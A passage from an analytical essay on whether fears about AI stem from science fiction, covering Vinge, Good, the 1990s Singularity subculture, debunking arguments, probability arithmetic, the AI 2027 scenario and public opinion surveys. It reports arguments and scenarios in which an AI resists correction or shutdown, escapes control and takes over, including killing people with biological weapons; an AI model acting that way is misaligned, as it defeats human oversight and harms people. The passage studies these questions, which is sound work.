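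This argument is about rivalry between companies and states, and neither man got it from a science fiction plot. A social scientist could examine it, and Farrell and Shalizi, who want more attention to institutions, might have found some common ground with both men.

Nine of the thirty numbered entries in Vinge's source list are stories or novels, two of them his own. For his main premises he mostly relied on scientists: Good for runaway machine intelligence, Ulam for the word "singularity", and the roboticist Hans Moravec for the hardware trend. He acknowledged that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of ordinary progress, and he cited the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as doubters. He tended to use fiction to picture consequences. Greg Bear's *Blood Music* illustrated how the world might change within hours, and a story by Larry Niven suggested that an immortal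 mind of fixed capacity might, after a few thousand years, repeat itself like a loop of tape.

Vinge used stories as evidence for one claim, that recognition of what was coming had spread between the 1960s and the 1980s. He cited a 1966 story and a 1983 magazine column of his own, as well as *Blood Music* and a novel that the physicist Hannes Alfvén wrote under the pen name Olof Johannesson.

Vinge also thought that science-fiction writers were the first to feel the effects of the idea. Those who tried to work out what technology would do had met "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations became unknowable quite soon. Ulam had already suggested that human affairs would change beyond recognition, but Vinge met this as a practical problem in his writing. If any part of the Singularity comes from fiction,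 it is probably the conviction that nobody can see past it.

*AI as Social Technology* describes the Singularity as a day after which machines casually eliminate humanity or people become like gods with superhuman servants. Vinge's paper includes both outcomes, but he was less sure of the choice between them than this description suggests. Even the best future he could imagine, in which people became their own successors, unsettled him because minds that could merge and copy themselves would have little in common with the people they had been. He ended by doubting that "good" and "evil" would apply to such a future.

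Farrell has also argued that Silicon Valley's main factions, those who expect AI to crush humanity and those who expect it to carry humanity to the stars, both descend from Vinge's essay. He calls this "Vinge's Fork" in *Vico's Singularity*, a post in his newsletter Programmable Mutter. The factions may well have taken these two outcomes from Vinge, but Good had described both in his work for IBM 34 years earlier.

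### Why people remember only the machines

Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, a sympathetic response to Farrell and Shalizi, asks why only one of Vinge's four routes to the singularity survived in popular memory. The other three kept people involved, as users of a network that became intelligent, as close partners of their computers, or through improvements to their own brains. "Singularity" now suggests machines that make people obsolete. The essay argues that events since 1993 have not favoured this version, because people and computers have instead become more closely linked.

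Compact's answer comes from the Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács, who used the word "reification" for the way relations between people come to look like independent things. Language models are made from human work, but users encounter them as independent agents. Compact argues that the story in which human activity becomes an alien power was bound to prevail in a society used to treating the products of labour this way.

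The documents suggest a more ordinary explanation, although this account fits the social-technology framing well. Vinge remarked in 1993 that when people spoke of creating superhuman beings, they were "usually imagining an AI project", so the narrowing had started before his paper could have had any effect. Good's argument also works more easily for machines than for people, because an engineer can rebuild a machine and let it design its successor within months, while each human generation takes years to grow up.

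Specialists also continued to discuss routes to superhuman intelligence other than AI. Vinge thought that combining people with computers was probably easier, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. He suggested chess tournaments for teams of people and machines, and thought the Internet might become superhuman before anything else did. He had hoped to show that combining people with computers was also safer, but admitted that he couldn't, partly because a reviewer had pointed out that it might create "a rather sinister elite". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) still devotes space to selecting embryos and copying human brains, which Current Affairs complains about. Any theory of why the public forgot these possibilities should also explain why Bostrom still considered them.

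### From a mailing list to the laboratories

In the 1990s a fairly small group took up these ideas and argued about them online. Many of them were Extropians, who hoped to use technology to extend human life and intelligence and ran a busy email list. In August 1997 Bostrom, then a young man, told the list that the first country to master nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule, might well gain "world dominion". Grant (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, replied with invented messages from Extropians in parallel universes, in which someone makes the same prediction about nuclear weapons in 1937 and about gunpowder in 1337.

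The joke uses a science-fiction device, but the disagreement is about strategy and history. One message cannot represent a whole list, but this one shows Bostrom considering, seventeen years before his book, whether the first to develop a powerful technology would gain control of everything.

The term "artificial general intelligence" appeared in the same circles in the same year. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He warned that nanotechnology and AGI would do far more than improve existing weapons. Fully automated military production, he argued, could make a confrontation between equal powers unstable, because neither could risk starting late.

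*Nanotechnology and International Security* explains the instability with arithmetic. If tiny factories can copy themselves every fifteen minutes, a country that starts an hour after its rival is four doublings behind, so the rival has sixteen times as many factories. AI as capable as a person would worsen the instability by removing people from the process altogether. Still, Gubrud thought it unlikely that any country would gain a decisive lead, since rivals would be hurrying to catch up. Bostrom reached the opposite conclusion.

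Gubrud wrote, rather scornfully, that science-fiction writers had "a lot of fun" with imaginary weapons. He thought military planners were prone to a similar fantasy, in which their own superweapons work perfectly and the enemy fails to respond sensibly. The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" comes from this paper on arms races, in which he warned against thinking like a science-fiction writer. AI was a natural subject for such a meeting. According to Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, people had been debating since the institute's first conference whether nanotechnology or AI would come first.

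Few people noticed Gubrud's phrase. In the early 2000s the AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel came up with the same phrase, apparently without knowing of his. They wanted a name that distinguished the field's original ambition from programs that did one task, and Goertzel co-edited a book with that title in 2007. Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. He has said that Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* persuaded him. The book is a popular forecast based on trends in computing power.

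The link between Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky is direct. As a teenager in 1996, Yudkowsky wrote "Staring into the Singularity", an essay that quoted Vinge's commentary in a collection of his short stories. Four years later he helped found the Singularity Institute, which took its name from Vinge's idea and later became an influential centre of worry about AI. Legg and Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through the institute's 2010 Singularity Summit, and Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers. This is good evidence for Farrell and Shalizi's statement that some of the people who built and funded modern AI believed in the Singularity.

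The Singularity Institute accepted Vinge's idea but dismissed a robot rebellion, in which machines come to resent their low status, as "the stuff of science fiction". It thought indifference was the more likely danger, since an AI might have other uses for the scarce resources people need. The institute said it wanted "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling".

The companies' official statements contain even less fiction. DeepMind's founders said they wanted to solve intelligence and then use it to solve other problems. In its December 2015 announcement, OpenAI said it aimed to advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, and that human-level AI could do enormous good or enormous damage. The announcement did not use the term AGI, but the company's 2018 charter did, defining it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. When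 Anthropic introduced itself in 2021, it emphasised making large AI systems more reliable and easier to understand and steer.

The choice between great benefit and great harm resembles Good's and Vinge's, and the overlap between the people involved makes some influence likely. But the resemblance alone doesn't prove it, because many people have said the same about nuclear physics. Founders may also have novels in mind even when a company announcement mentions none. They are franker in essays. Dario Amodei, one of the founders of Anthropic, complained in 2024 that the term AGI had picked up too much "sci-fi baggage", but near the end of the same essay he used a novel by Iain M. Banks to explain what a good future might be like. Fiction seems to have helped him picture that future, while his reasons for expecting powerful AI came from how neural networks behaved as they grew.

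### Ideas that went both ways

The case of the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem shows why resemblance is weak evidence of influence. His 1960s treatise *Summa Technologiae* anticipated machine intelligence, virtual reality and searching a web of information. nworbmot's *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* also finds a forerunner of language models in his stories. But the treatise went almost unnoticed, and nobody published a full English translation until 2014. Most Silicon Valley engineers could not have read it, although a comparison of the contents alone might suggest that they had copied Lem.

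Elsewhere, the borrowing between science fiction and science is well documented, and it goes in both directions. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, notes that the word "robot" moved into science from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* Asimov's laws of robotics, which Vinge discussed as a serious if hopeless proposal for controlling machines, came from short stories. The ban on thinking machines that Vinge cited as a futile law comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, where it follows a crusade called the Butlerian Jihad. Sci Phi Journal explains that name as an allusion to Samuel Butler. Butler's joke about Darwin therefore reached Vinge's paper for NASA through a novel, 130 years later.

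Scientists have influenced films too. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and Good both advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Minsky had written in 1966 that programs with a real ability to improve themselves would begin a rapid evolution. Two theorists of self-improving machines therefore helped to prepare the character of HAL, the film's murderous computer, to which some people trace fear of AI.

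In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a highly critical survey of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) agrees that science fiction and technology influence each other. Grba thinks the fiction has inspired several generations of engineers but can also turn certain ideas into accepted wisdom, whether or not they are sound. Grba traces the idea of runaway AI to von Neumann and Good, and from them to Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge. That places the core of the theory outside fiction, although Grba is not trying to make the theory look respectable.

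The films' plots also differ from the theory. In the best-known films Goode discusses, such as *2001*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, a machine becomes self-aware and turns on its makers. Good's argument requires only a machine that is skilled at engineering, not one that is self-aware or rebels. Goode finds a closer match in *Her* (2013), in which a lonely man falls in love with a computer program that joins a group of AIs that keep upgrading themselves, and leaves him behind. The theory was half a century old by then, so the film probably took this idea from the theorists.

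### The charge of misreading

Some critics accept that technologists are steeped in science fiction but object to how they read it. The historian Jill Lepore makes this case in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026). Her "artificial state" is one in which machines owned by corporations govern people without their consent. She finds this fantasy in fiction as far back as the 1860s, nearly always portrayed as a nightmare. In *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong*, an interview with Kane, she praises E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live in separate cells and depend on a machine for everything until it breaks down.

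When Kane asked what the builders of this state were getting wrong in the books they loved, Lepore cited the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who has argued that the real danger to civilisation is runaway capitalism. On this reading, a story about a machine that ruins everything else in pursuit of one goal is really about companies, and a technologist who takes it as a literal forecast about software has misunderstood it. That technologist may also be running the kind of company it describes.

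Finn makes a similar complaint in his October 2026 column. He cannot see how anyone who understood *The Terminator*, or even *Her*, could treat it as a goal. He also notices a contradiction in the industry's position that AI is extremely dangerous and that the people saying so must build it as fast as possible.

Finn has a point about *Her*, since the assistant in the film that Altman alluded to ends up abandoning her user. But the contradiction that bothers Finn need not come from bad reading. Vinge had written some of the nightmares and understood them well, but he still concluded that whoever held back would be overtaken. Someone who believed that could read every dystopia correctly and still decide to build the machine first. The belief may be mistaken or self-serving, and it suits people with shares in an AI company. But it is an argument about competition, so teaching executives to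 read Forster more carefully would not answer it.

The charge of misreading also needs better evidence about what founders took from the stories. Lepore and Finn show what the stories contain and what the companies are doing, and infer the misreading from the difference between the two. To confirm it, a historian would need letters, interviews or early business plans in which founders said what they took from a particular book. Amodei's use of Banks is evidence of this kind, but it does not help the critics much, because Banks wrote about a society in which people and superintelligent machines live together fairly happily.

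### Which version of the claim holds up

Taken literally, the claim that AI debates grow out of 1990s science fiction is wrong about the date and at best half right about the fiction. By 1951 Turing had warned of machines taking control, and by 1959 Good had described an intelligence explosion. Good reported that neural networks had influenced him. Farrell and Shalizi partly allow for this when they write that Vinge produced "essays and novels". Vinge's essay mattered more than his novels, and its main argument relied on the ideas of scientists.

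The documents give good support to a narrower claim than Farrell and Shalizi's: today's AI companies grew partly out of a 1990s subculture that took the Singularity seriously. That decade, Vinge gave an older speculation its popular name, the Singularity, and a new predicted date. A small community of people who mostly knew one another's work, and often loved the same novels, adopted it as a cause. Members founded institutes, ran conferences and revived the ambition of general AI, and some went on to start or fund the leading laboratories. The documents do not show that the founders believed in the Singularity because of the novels, or that nobody would have tried to build AGI without Vinge. Turing and Good were discussing intelligent machines at Bletchley Park before Vinge was born.

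## Whether an origin in fiction weakens a warning

Rejecting a claim just because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Someone who learned from a detective novel that arsenic is poisonous still knows something true about arsenic. Similarly, if a diary showed that a Vinge novel had convinced the founder of an AI company that machines would one day escape human control, historians would know where the belief came from, but that would not make escape any less likely. The same fallacy would also lead us to reject Farrell and Shalizi's theory, since Shalizi has said that a fantasy novel reminded him of the idea of a past Singularity.

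The origin of a belief can still matter. A man who thinks his local football team is the best in the country because he grew up next to its stadium would think so however badly it played, so his opinion is almost no evidence of how good the team is. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. It uses the explanation of a belief to conclude that the belief is poorly supported. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds such arguments in disputes about morality, mathematics, religion and colour.

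To apply this to AI with invented numbers, suppose an outsider who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 20% learns that an engineer expects one. Suppose also that 60% of such engineers would expect an explosion if one were coming. If 60% would also expect it when none was coming, because they all grew up on the same novels, the engineer's opinion provides no evidence either way and the outsider should stay at 20%. If only 20% would expect it when none was coming, the opinion is three times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. The outsider's odds then rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%.

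A successful debunking would lower the outsider's estimate from 43% back to 20% but no further, because it removes one reason to believe the danger is real without giving any reason to think it isn't.

### What a debunker would have to show

To debunk warnings about AI by tracing them to fiction, a critic has to show that stories explain why people believe the warnings, and that those people would have believed them even if the facts about machines had been different. The documents partly support the first point, because members of a 1990s subculture shared both novels and expectations. But the documents also show that Good named neural networks as an influence and that Vinge relied on trends in computer hardware.

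Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* discusses factors, such as upbringing, that shape people's beliefs about God or politics without bearing on whether those beliefs are true. A shared taste in novels looks like such a factor. However, *Epistemology of debunking* (2026), a teaching handout, points out that a belief's causes can include good reasons for it. For example, Vinge, a science-fiction writer, argued that competition would defeat any ban on advanced AI. A reader who accepted this was accepting an argument that anyone can check.

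Even if a critic showed both things, there could be independent reasons to believe the warning. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the usual case for expecting AI to escape control. It is hard to specify what people want a machine to do. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running and to acquire resources, since it can't achieve the goal otherwise. It would therefore tend to resist correction, and if it had improved itself far beyond human ability, it would probably succeed. The paper illustrates the first step with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Goals would still be hard to specify if nobody had ever heard that story.

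A critic can attack any of these premises. Shalizi, for example, denies that language models have goals at all. But that is a claim about machines, and it would be just as strong or weak if Vinge had never written fiction.

Measurements are an even better defence, because how much AI speeds up AI research, or how often a model interferes with attempts to shut it down, does not depend on what the researchers read as teenagers. Their reading may still have affected which experiments they thought to run. Clever people can also invent arguments for something they already believe, so a long list of arguments from one community deserves less weight than its length suggests.

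This leaves AI risk among what Yarandi, in *On the practical significance of irrelevant factors*, calls "gray cases", in which people learn something worrying about where a belief came from, but not enough to justify giving it up. The sensible response is to check whether the belief is true. So when a warning about AI sounds like science fiction, it is fair to ask for evidence, but not to dismiss the warning for that reason.

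### Good stories and bad forecasts

Stories could also distort people's estimates of a real danger, as writers who warn about AI have themselves pointed out. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, suggested that films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, and called the result good-story bias. Films often show heroes beating back an invasion of robots. Humanity dying out suddenly and without warning might be much more probable, but films hardly ever show it because it "wouldn't be much fun to watch".

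Bostrom advised correcting for this bias by giving more weight to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones, and thought the estimate of the total risk might rise as a result. For example, someone who puts a robot war at 8% and an undramatic catastrophe at 2% might change these to 2% and 10%. Their estimate of the total risk would rise from 10% to 12%, even though they now think a robot war is much less likely.

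According to Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky named a related mistake, generalising from fictional evidence, in a 2003 talk. He explained it in a 2007 post, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, after hearing too many people respond to any mention of advanced AI by bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. His main complaint is that a storyteller can't say "I don't know". He parodies an author who tries to, giving the hero a 30% chance of carrying a titanium sword and a 20% chance of carrying a crowbar. A real novelist has to choose one weapon and make other such choices on every page. A short label like "the *Matrix* scenario" then makes hundreds of arbitrary choices feel like a single idea.

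Yudkowsky measures the evidence a claim needs in bits, each of which doubles the odds that the claim is true. He treats the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, as a hundred-bit claim, so its odds start at about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. After 98 bits of evidence the odds would be 1 to 4, and only five more bits would make them 8 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed before the idea deserves a yes-or-no question, and people who begin by asking whether AI will put us in capsules have skipped the step of gathering it.

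He also thought that films direct attention to the wrong questions. A war between people and machines has a villain, so viewers ask who will win instead of what other kinds of machine mind engineers might build. They also ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war?" as if the events of a film had happened on some other planet. They do this even though they don't take the films for prophecies, and nobody took shelter on the date the *Terminator* series gave for nuclear war.

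Yudkowsky admits that he has treated fiction as evidence himself. When someone cited a weak character in a Vinge novel as evidence that connecting brains to computers would not help much, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character. In the same post he contrasts marching robot armies with a superintelligence "snapping nanotechnological fingers", which is also a vivid image.

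Bostrom did rather better by including a class of slow endings, called "whimpers", such as evolutionary pressures gradually eroding what people value. He then gave what he described as a subjective opinion, that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. He knew about the bias but had no way to measure how much it still affected that number.

In 2002, he gave sudden extinction as an example of an ending that nobody would film. It is now the best-known story told by people who worry about AI, so readers who want to correct for good-story bias should perhaps discount it a little. They should probably give more weight to the duller losses that concern Farrell and Shalizi, such as an agency that stops hearing from people with unusual problems.

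### Five steps at 70%

Detail has an effect on probability that is easy to calculate and hard to feel. Take a scenario with five steps. AI learns to do the work of AI researchers, this produces superintelligence, the superintelligence has aims its developers did not intend, nobody corrects it in time, and it takes control. Suppose each step has a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of getting that far falls from 70% after the first step to 49%, 34%, 24% and finally about 17%:

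0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

Someone who finds each step likely may think the whole story is likely, when on these numbers it probably won't happen. If there is a one in ten chance that the AI would then attack with biological weapons, the story with this sixth detail has a probability of 1.7%. Yet readers may find this version more believable because they can picture it. People commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination of events more likely than one of its parts.

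The same arithmetic can mislead in the other direction. AI might also end up in control because officials slowly handed decisions to systems they could not check, or because someone deliberately released an AI with harmful aims. If each of these routes also had a 17% chance, and the three were independent, the chance that at least one of them happened would be:

1 − (0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83) ≈ 0.43

Without rounding the intermediate steps, the answer is 42%. So a critic can show that one scenario is improbable without showing that its outcome is improbable.

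The routes are unlikely to be fully independent, though. They might all require AI that is good at long-term planning. If that shared first step has a 70% chance, the total is 39%, but if it has a 10% chance, the total falls below 6%, and writing more warnings about the later steps doesn't raise it. A sceptic can also make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into ten steps and giving each a 70% chance, which leaves less than 3%. But once a superintelligence with the wrong aims has escaped correction, the chance that it takes control might be much higher than 70%.

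### *AI 2027* as a test

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a story meant as a forecast, which is a use Yudkowsky had said stories were bad for. "Our goal is predictive accuracy", they write. An invented American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, China steals one of its models, and by the end of 2027 OpenBrain has a superintelligence. In one ending the race continues, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which happens to work.

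The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and got comments from more than 100 people. Alexander then rewrote the text, and the other authors credit him with "the fun parts of the story".

They also wrote supporting forecasts, not all of which shaped the story. Lifland told Filan (2026), in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP, that they made the estimates of computing power early and used them directly in the scenario. The forecasts of when superhuman AI would arrive, and how fast it would then improve, came later and mostly explained their reasoning.

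By the time *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028. Alexander says in *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 partly because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and partly "because it would be annoying to change". He suggests reading the scenario as a fast one, at about the 80th percentile. Updating a plot with two governments and a spy operation would have taken much longer than updating a table of probabilities. Many readers then focused on the year in the title, more than Lifland had expected.

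Lifland said the team chose a story because people are more likely to read it to the end, and because the danger "feels more pressing or real" than in an abstract argument. That is almost exactly the effect Yudkowsky warned about. Lifland also gave better reasons, such as letting critics point to the exact step they reject. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offers $100 for finding an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. But Lifland told Filan that the alternatives people sent in were less exciting than the team had hoped. Yudkowsky had thought the worst thing about borrowing other people's imaginations was that people stop using their own.

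In the story, the AI ends up valuing things like power and survival for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving that outcome only a 10% or 20% chance, but the team had to choose something. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, since keeping people alive would take very little of its resources. So even if AI does take over, he thinks the scene readers probably remember best, in which it kills everyone, is less likely than not, though the takeover doesn't depend on that scene.

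Lifland pointed out an opposite danger in always choosing the most likely next step. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who works this way will never include it, even though the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%. The resulting story would be too uneventful, and he thinks theirs may have been.

The method behind the hopeful ending is more troubling. The team tried to write one in which the world slowed down long enough to be safe, but could not make it seem realistic. Lifland took this as a sign of how hard such an outcome would be to achieve. He may be right, but the team may also have failed because a long, muddled recovery involving hundreds of committees is difficult to make into a story.

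Farrell objects in *Understanding AI as a social technology* that *AI 2027* "distils the ideas of two dead writers", Vinge and Lovecraft. *AI 2027* takes runaway improvement from Vinge, stretching it from hours to a few years, and the shoggoth, a servant with hidden aims, from Lovecraft. Farrell thinks the scenario's technical arguments rest on these metaphors.

Farrell has a good case that Vinge had some influence, given how the idea of the Singularity reached this community. His case for Lovecraft is weaker. By his own account, engineers adopted the image of the shoggoth because language models already seemed changeable in the same way.

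A better test is to remove both metaphors and look at the claims that remain. In *AI 2027*, the runaway improvement depends on a quantity that people can try to measure, called the progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The fear of hidden aims depends on the claim that a company can write down how its model should behave and train it accordingly, but can't look inside to see whether the training worked. That claim could be false, but the link to Lovecraft isn't evidence either way.

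The scenario's later forecasts have weaker support. Its authors call their forecasts through 2026 much better grounded than the rest, and say that AI's rise past human researchers in 2027 could plausibly go about five times faster or slower. Since publication they have moved their dates both earlier and later, which suggests that evidence affects their views. A debunker could reply that they have changed only the dates and kept the same plot.

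### Stories in which everything turns out fine

Reassuring stories deserve the same treatment. One familiar story is that people panic about each new technology, then get used to it, and that AI will be no different. Narayanan and Kapoor don't tell it so crudely, since they expect AI to have large and unpredictable effects on society. But many people believe the crude version, and some would believe it even if it were false, because it is comforting and doesn't require them to do anything.

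It also relies on a record that only survivors can write. If nine in ten civilisations destroyed themselves with some invention, everyone in the remaining tenth would still look back on an unbroken series of inventions that had turned out all right. Bostrom concludes more generally that humanity's survival so far is not good evidence that humans are hard to wipe out. This argument applies only to disasters that leave nobody to record them. People can still learn from the records of smaller accidents and near misses.

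Yudkowsky argues in *Cognitive biases* that people may learn the wrong thing from small hazards, treating the ones they have experienced as an upper limit on what could happen. A town that has stopped its regular minor floods starts building on the flood plain, and the next big flood does far more damage.

Reassuring stories also depend on a series of steps. Suppose a safe outcome requires that companies adopt AI slowly, that governments use the extra time well, that criminals also adopt it slowly, and that no laboratory loses control of an unreleased system. If each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 66%. An optimist would object that safety doesn't require all four, because any one of several barriers could stop a disaster. Neither side can settle this disagreement by calling the other's view a story.

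The reassuring story draws on the real history of electricity and computers, which gives it one clear advantage over *The Terminator*. The slow spread of those technologies is evidence about how organisations change, but it is weaker evidence about a company using AI on its own research, where it needs no customers and can reorganise its own staff. Narayanan and Kapoor think outside obstacles would slow the building of powerful AI as well as its use, while in *AI 2027* most of the decisive events happen inside one company.

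## Surveys and experiments on how stories affect people's views

Bostrom and Yudkowsky relied on examples when they argued that films distort people's ideas about AI. Other researchers have surveyed people about what they read and what they fear, and some have run experiments to test whether reading something changes people's answers. The results give little reason to think that warnings of an AI catastrophe make people forget AI's present harms. They are much weaker evidence about whether a lifetime of stories about AI has shaped people's beliefs.

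### What AI researchers read and believe

For *What AI researchers read* (2022), Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the UK about their leisure reading. They found that literature played a part in what the researchers studied, why they had entered the field, and how they bonded with colleagues, explained their work to outsiders, thought about ethics and pictured the society their work might lead to.

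Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, gives examples of how fiction has influenced researchers. Asimov's robot stories made one researcher want to become an expert in cognitive robotics. Another recalled that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made a team working on network technology think about a cooler interface, though it did not give them their research ideas. A third, who worked on computers that respond to emotion, credited Agatha Christie with improving her understanding of people. One major AI centre named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a signal that she ought to read them.

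Dillon thinks stories rarely inspire a technology directly, and that many of the famous cases are apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to *Wireless World*, though people often credit him with inventing it in a story. Clarke's fictional space elevator did inspire Marvin Minsky to spend six months trying to design a real one, without success.

Twenty interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and people who agree to talk about novels will probably think of one that mattered. Still, the answers fit the history of the AI companies fairly well. Fiction attracted people to the field and gave them things to talk about, while most of their technical ideas came from elsewhere. The interviews do not show that anyone took an estimate of AI's dangers from a novel. Some researchers mentioned films like *The Terminator* to the public only to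 explain how little the films resembled the science.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed specialists about AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Of the participants, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were generally overstated.

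The specialists' answers formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that would never have its own goals and that people could always turn off. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The specialists therefore disagree about the same question as Shalizi and people who fear loss of control.

Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that a machine with almost any goal would try to keep running. People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the reading may not have caused the worry.

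Field also suggests that public discussion often presents a cartoonish version of the danger, like the one in *The Terminator*. Fiction may therefore have made experts less worried about AI, by making the danger look cartoonish. One respondent said the top misconception was that AGI would become conscious and "try to eliminate humans like many movies." But the survey did not ask what respondents had watched, so this explanation is a guess. The sample may also be unusual, since only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the work.

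### What the public has heard

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed 1,078 people in the UK and weighted the answers to represent the population. The survey predates ChatGPT, so its percentages are out of date. But they also asked people to describe AI to a friend in their own words, which is a good test of whether films are the first thing that comes to mind. Of the 622 people who answered, 25% mentioned robots and 7.7% expressed anxiety without being prompted. Only 14 people (about 2%) mentioned fiction, of whom six named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*.

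People can absorb an idea from a film without naming the film in a survey. Cave and colleagues note that AI on screen usually has a body, which may help explain why so many respondents mentioned robots. They also asked about eight claims based on common themes in English-language stories about intelligent machines. Respondents said whether they had heard each claim in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it, and how likely they thought it was to come true.

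| What AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Make computers more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Strengthen the country's military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Make people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
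| Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Many people feared that machines would become more powerful than humans, but slightly more people feared that machines would replace them. Respondents with less education and lower incomes were less likely to have heard that computers might become more powerful than people (39%, compared with 47% of other respondents). This surprised Cave and colleagues, because British tabloids often illustrate AI news with pictures from the *Terminator* films. The survey cannot separate the influence of films from that of newspapers, because its questions were about "the media" as a whole.

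Americans have become more worried about AI in recent years. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. In an October poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Americans want to slow the technology down but not stop it, and that they are optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs.

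The number who fear extinction depends heavily on the question:

- Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction.
- In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that some technology, which need not be AI, would end the human race.
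- The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents warned of a moderate risk.
- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

These figures can all be right, because a person can think extinction unlikely and still be concerned about it, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. But writers can choose a poll to support the claim that fear of AI is a fringe view, or the claim that nearly everyone shares it.

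The polls give little sign that fear of extinction crowds out other worries. In YouGov's survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, roughly twice as many as feared for the human race. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Of those who thought AI would probably cause human extinction, more than nine in ten, or a quarter of all voters, left it off their list.

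Recent changes in opinion are also hard to attribute to old films. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. People in both groups had seen *The Terminator* before 2023, so it doesn't easily explain why concern then rose only among liberals. News and politics are more plausible causes, although familiar stories may have affected how people understood the news.

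People also have more direct experience of AI now. About half of American adults used chatbots by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. Pew's June survey found that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% between 2024 and 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 rose only from 69% to 72%. The Ada Lovelace Institute's report on British attitudes, *How do people feel about AI* (2025), criticizes research for usually treating AI as a single thing instead of asking about particular uses. Someone might welcome software that reads X-rays but object to software that decides benefit claims, and a question about "AI" would not show this difference.

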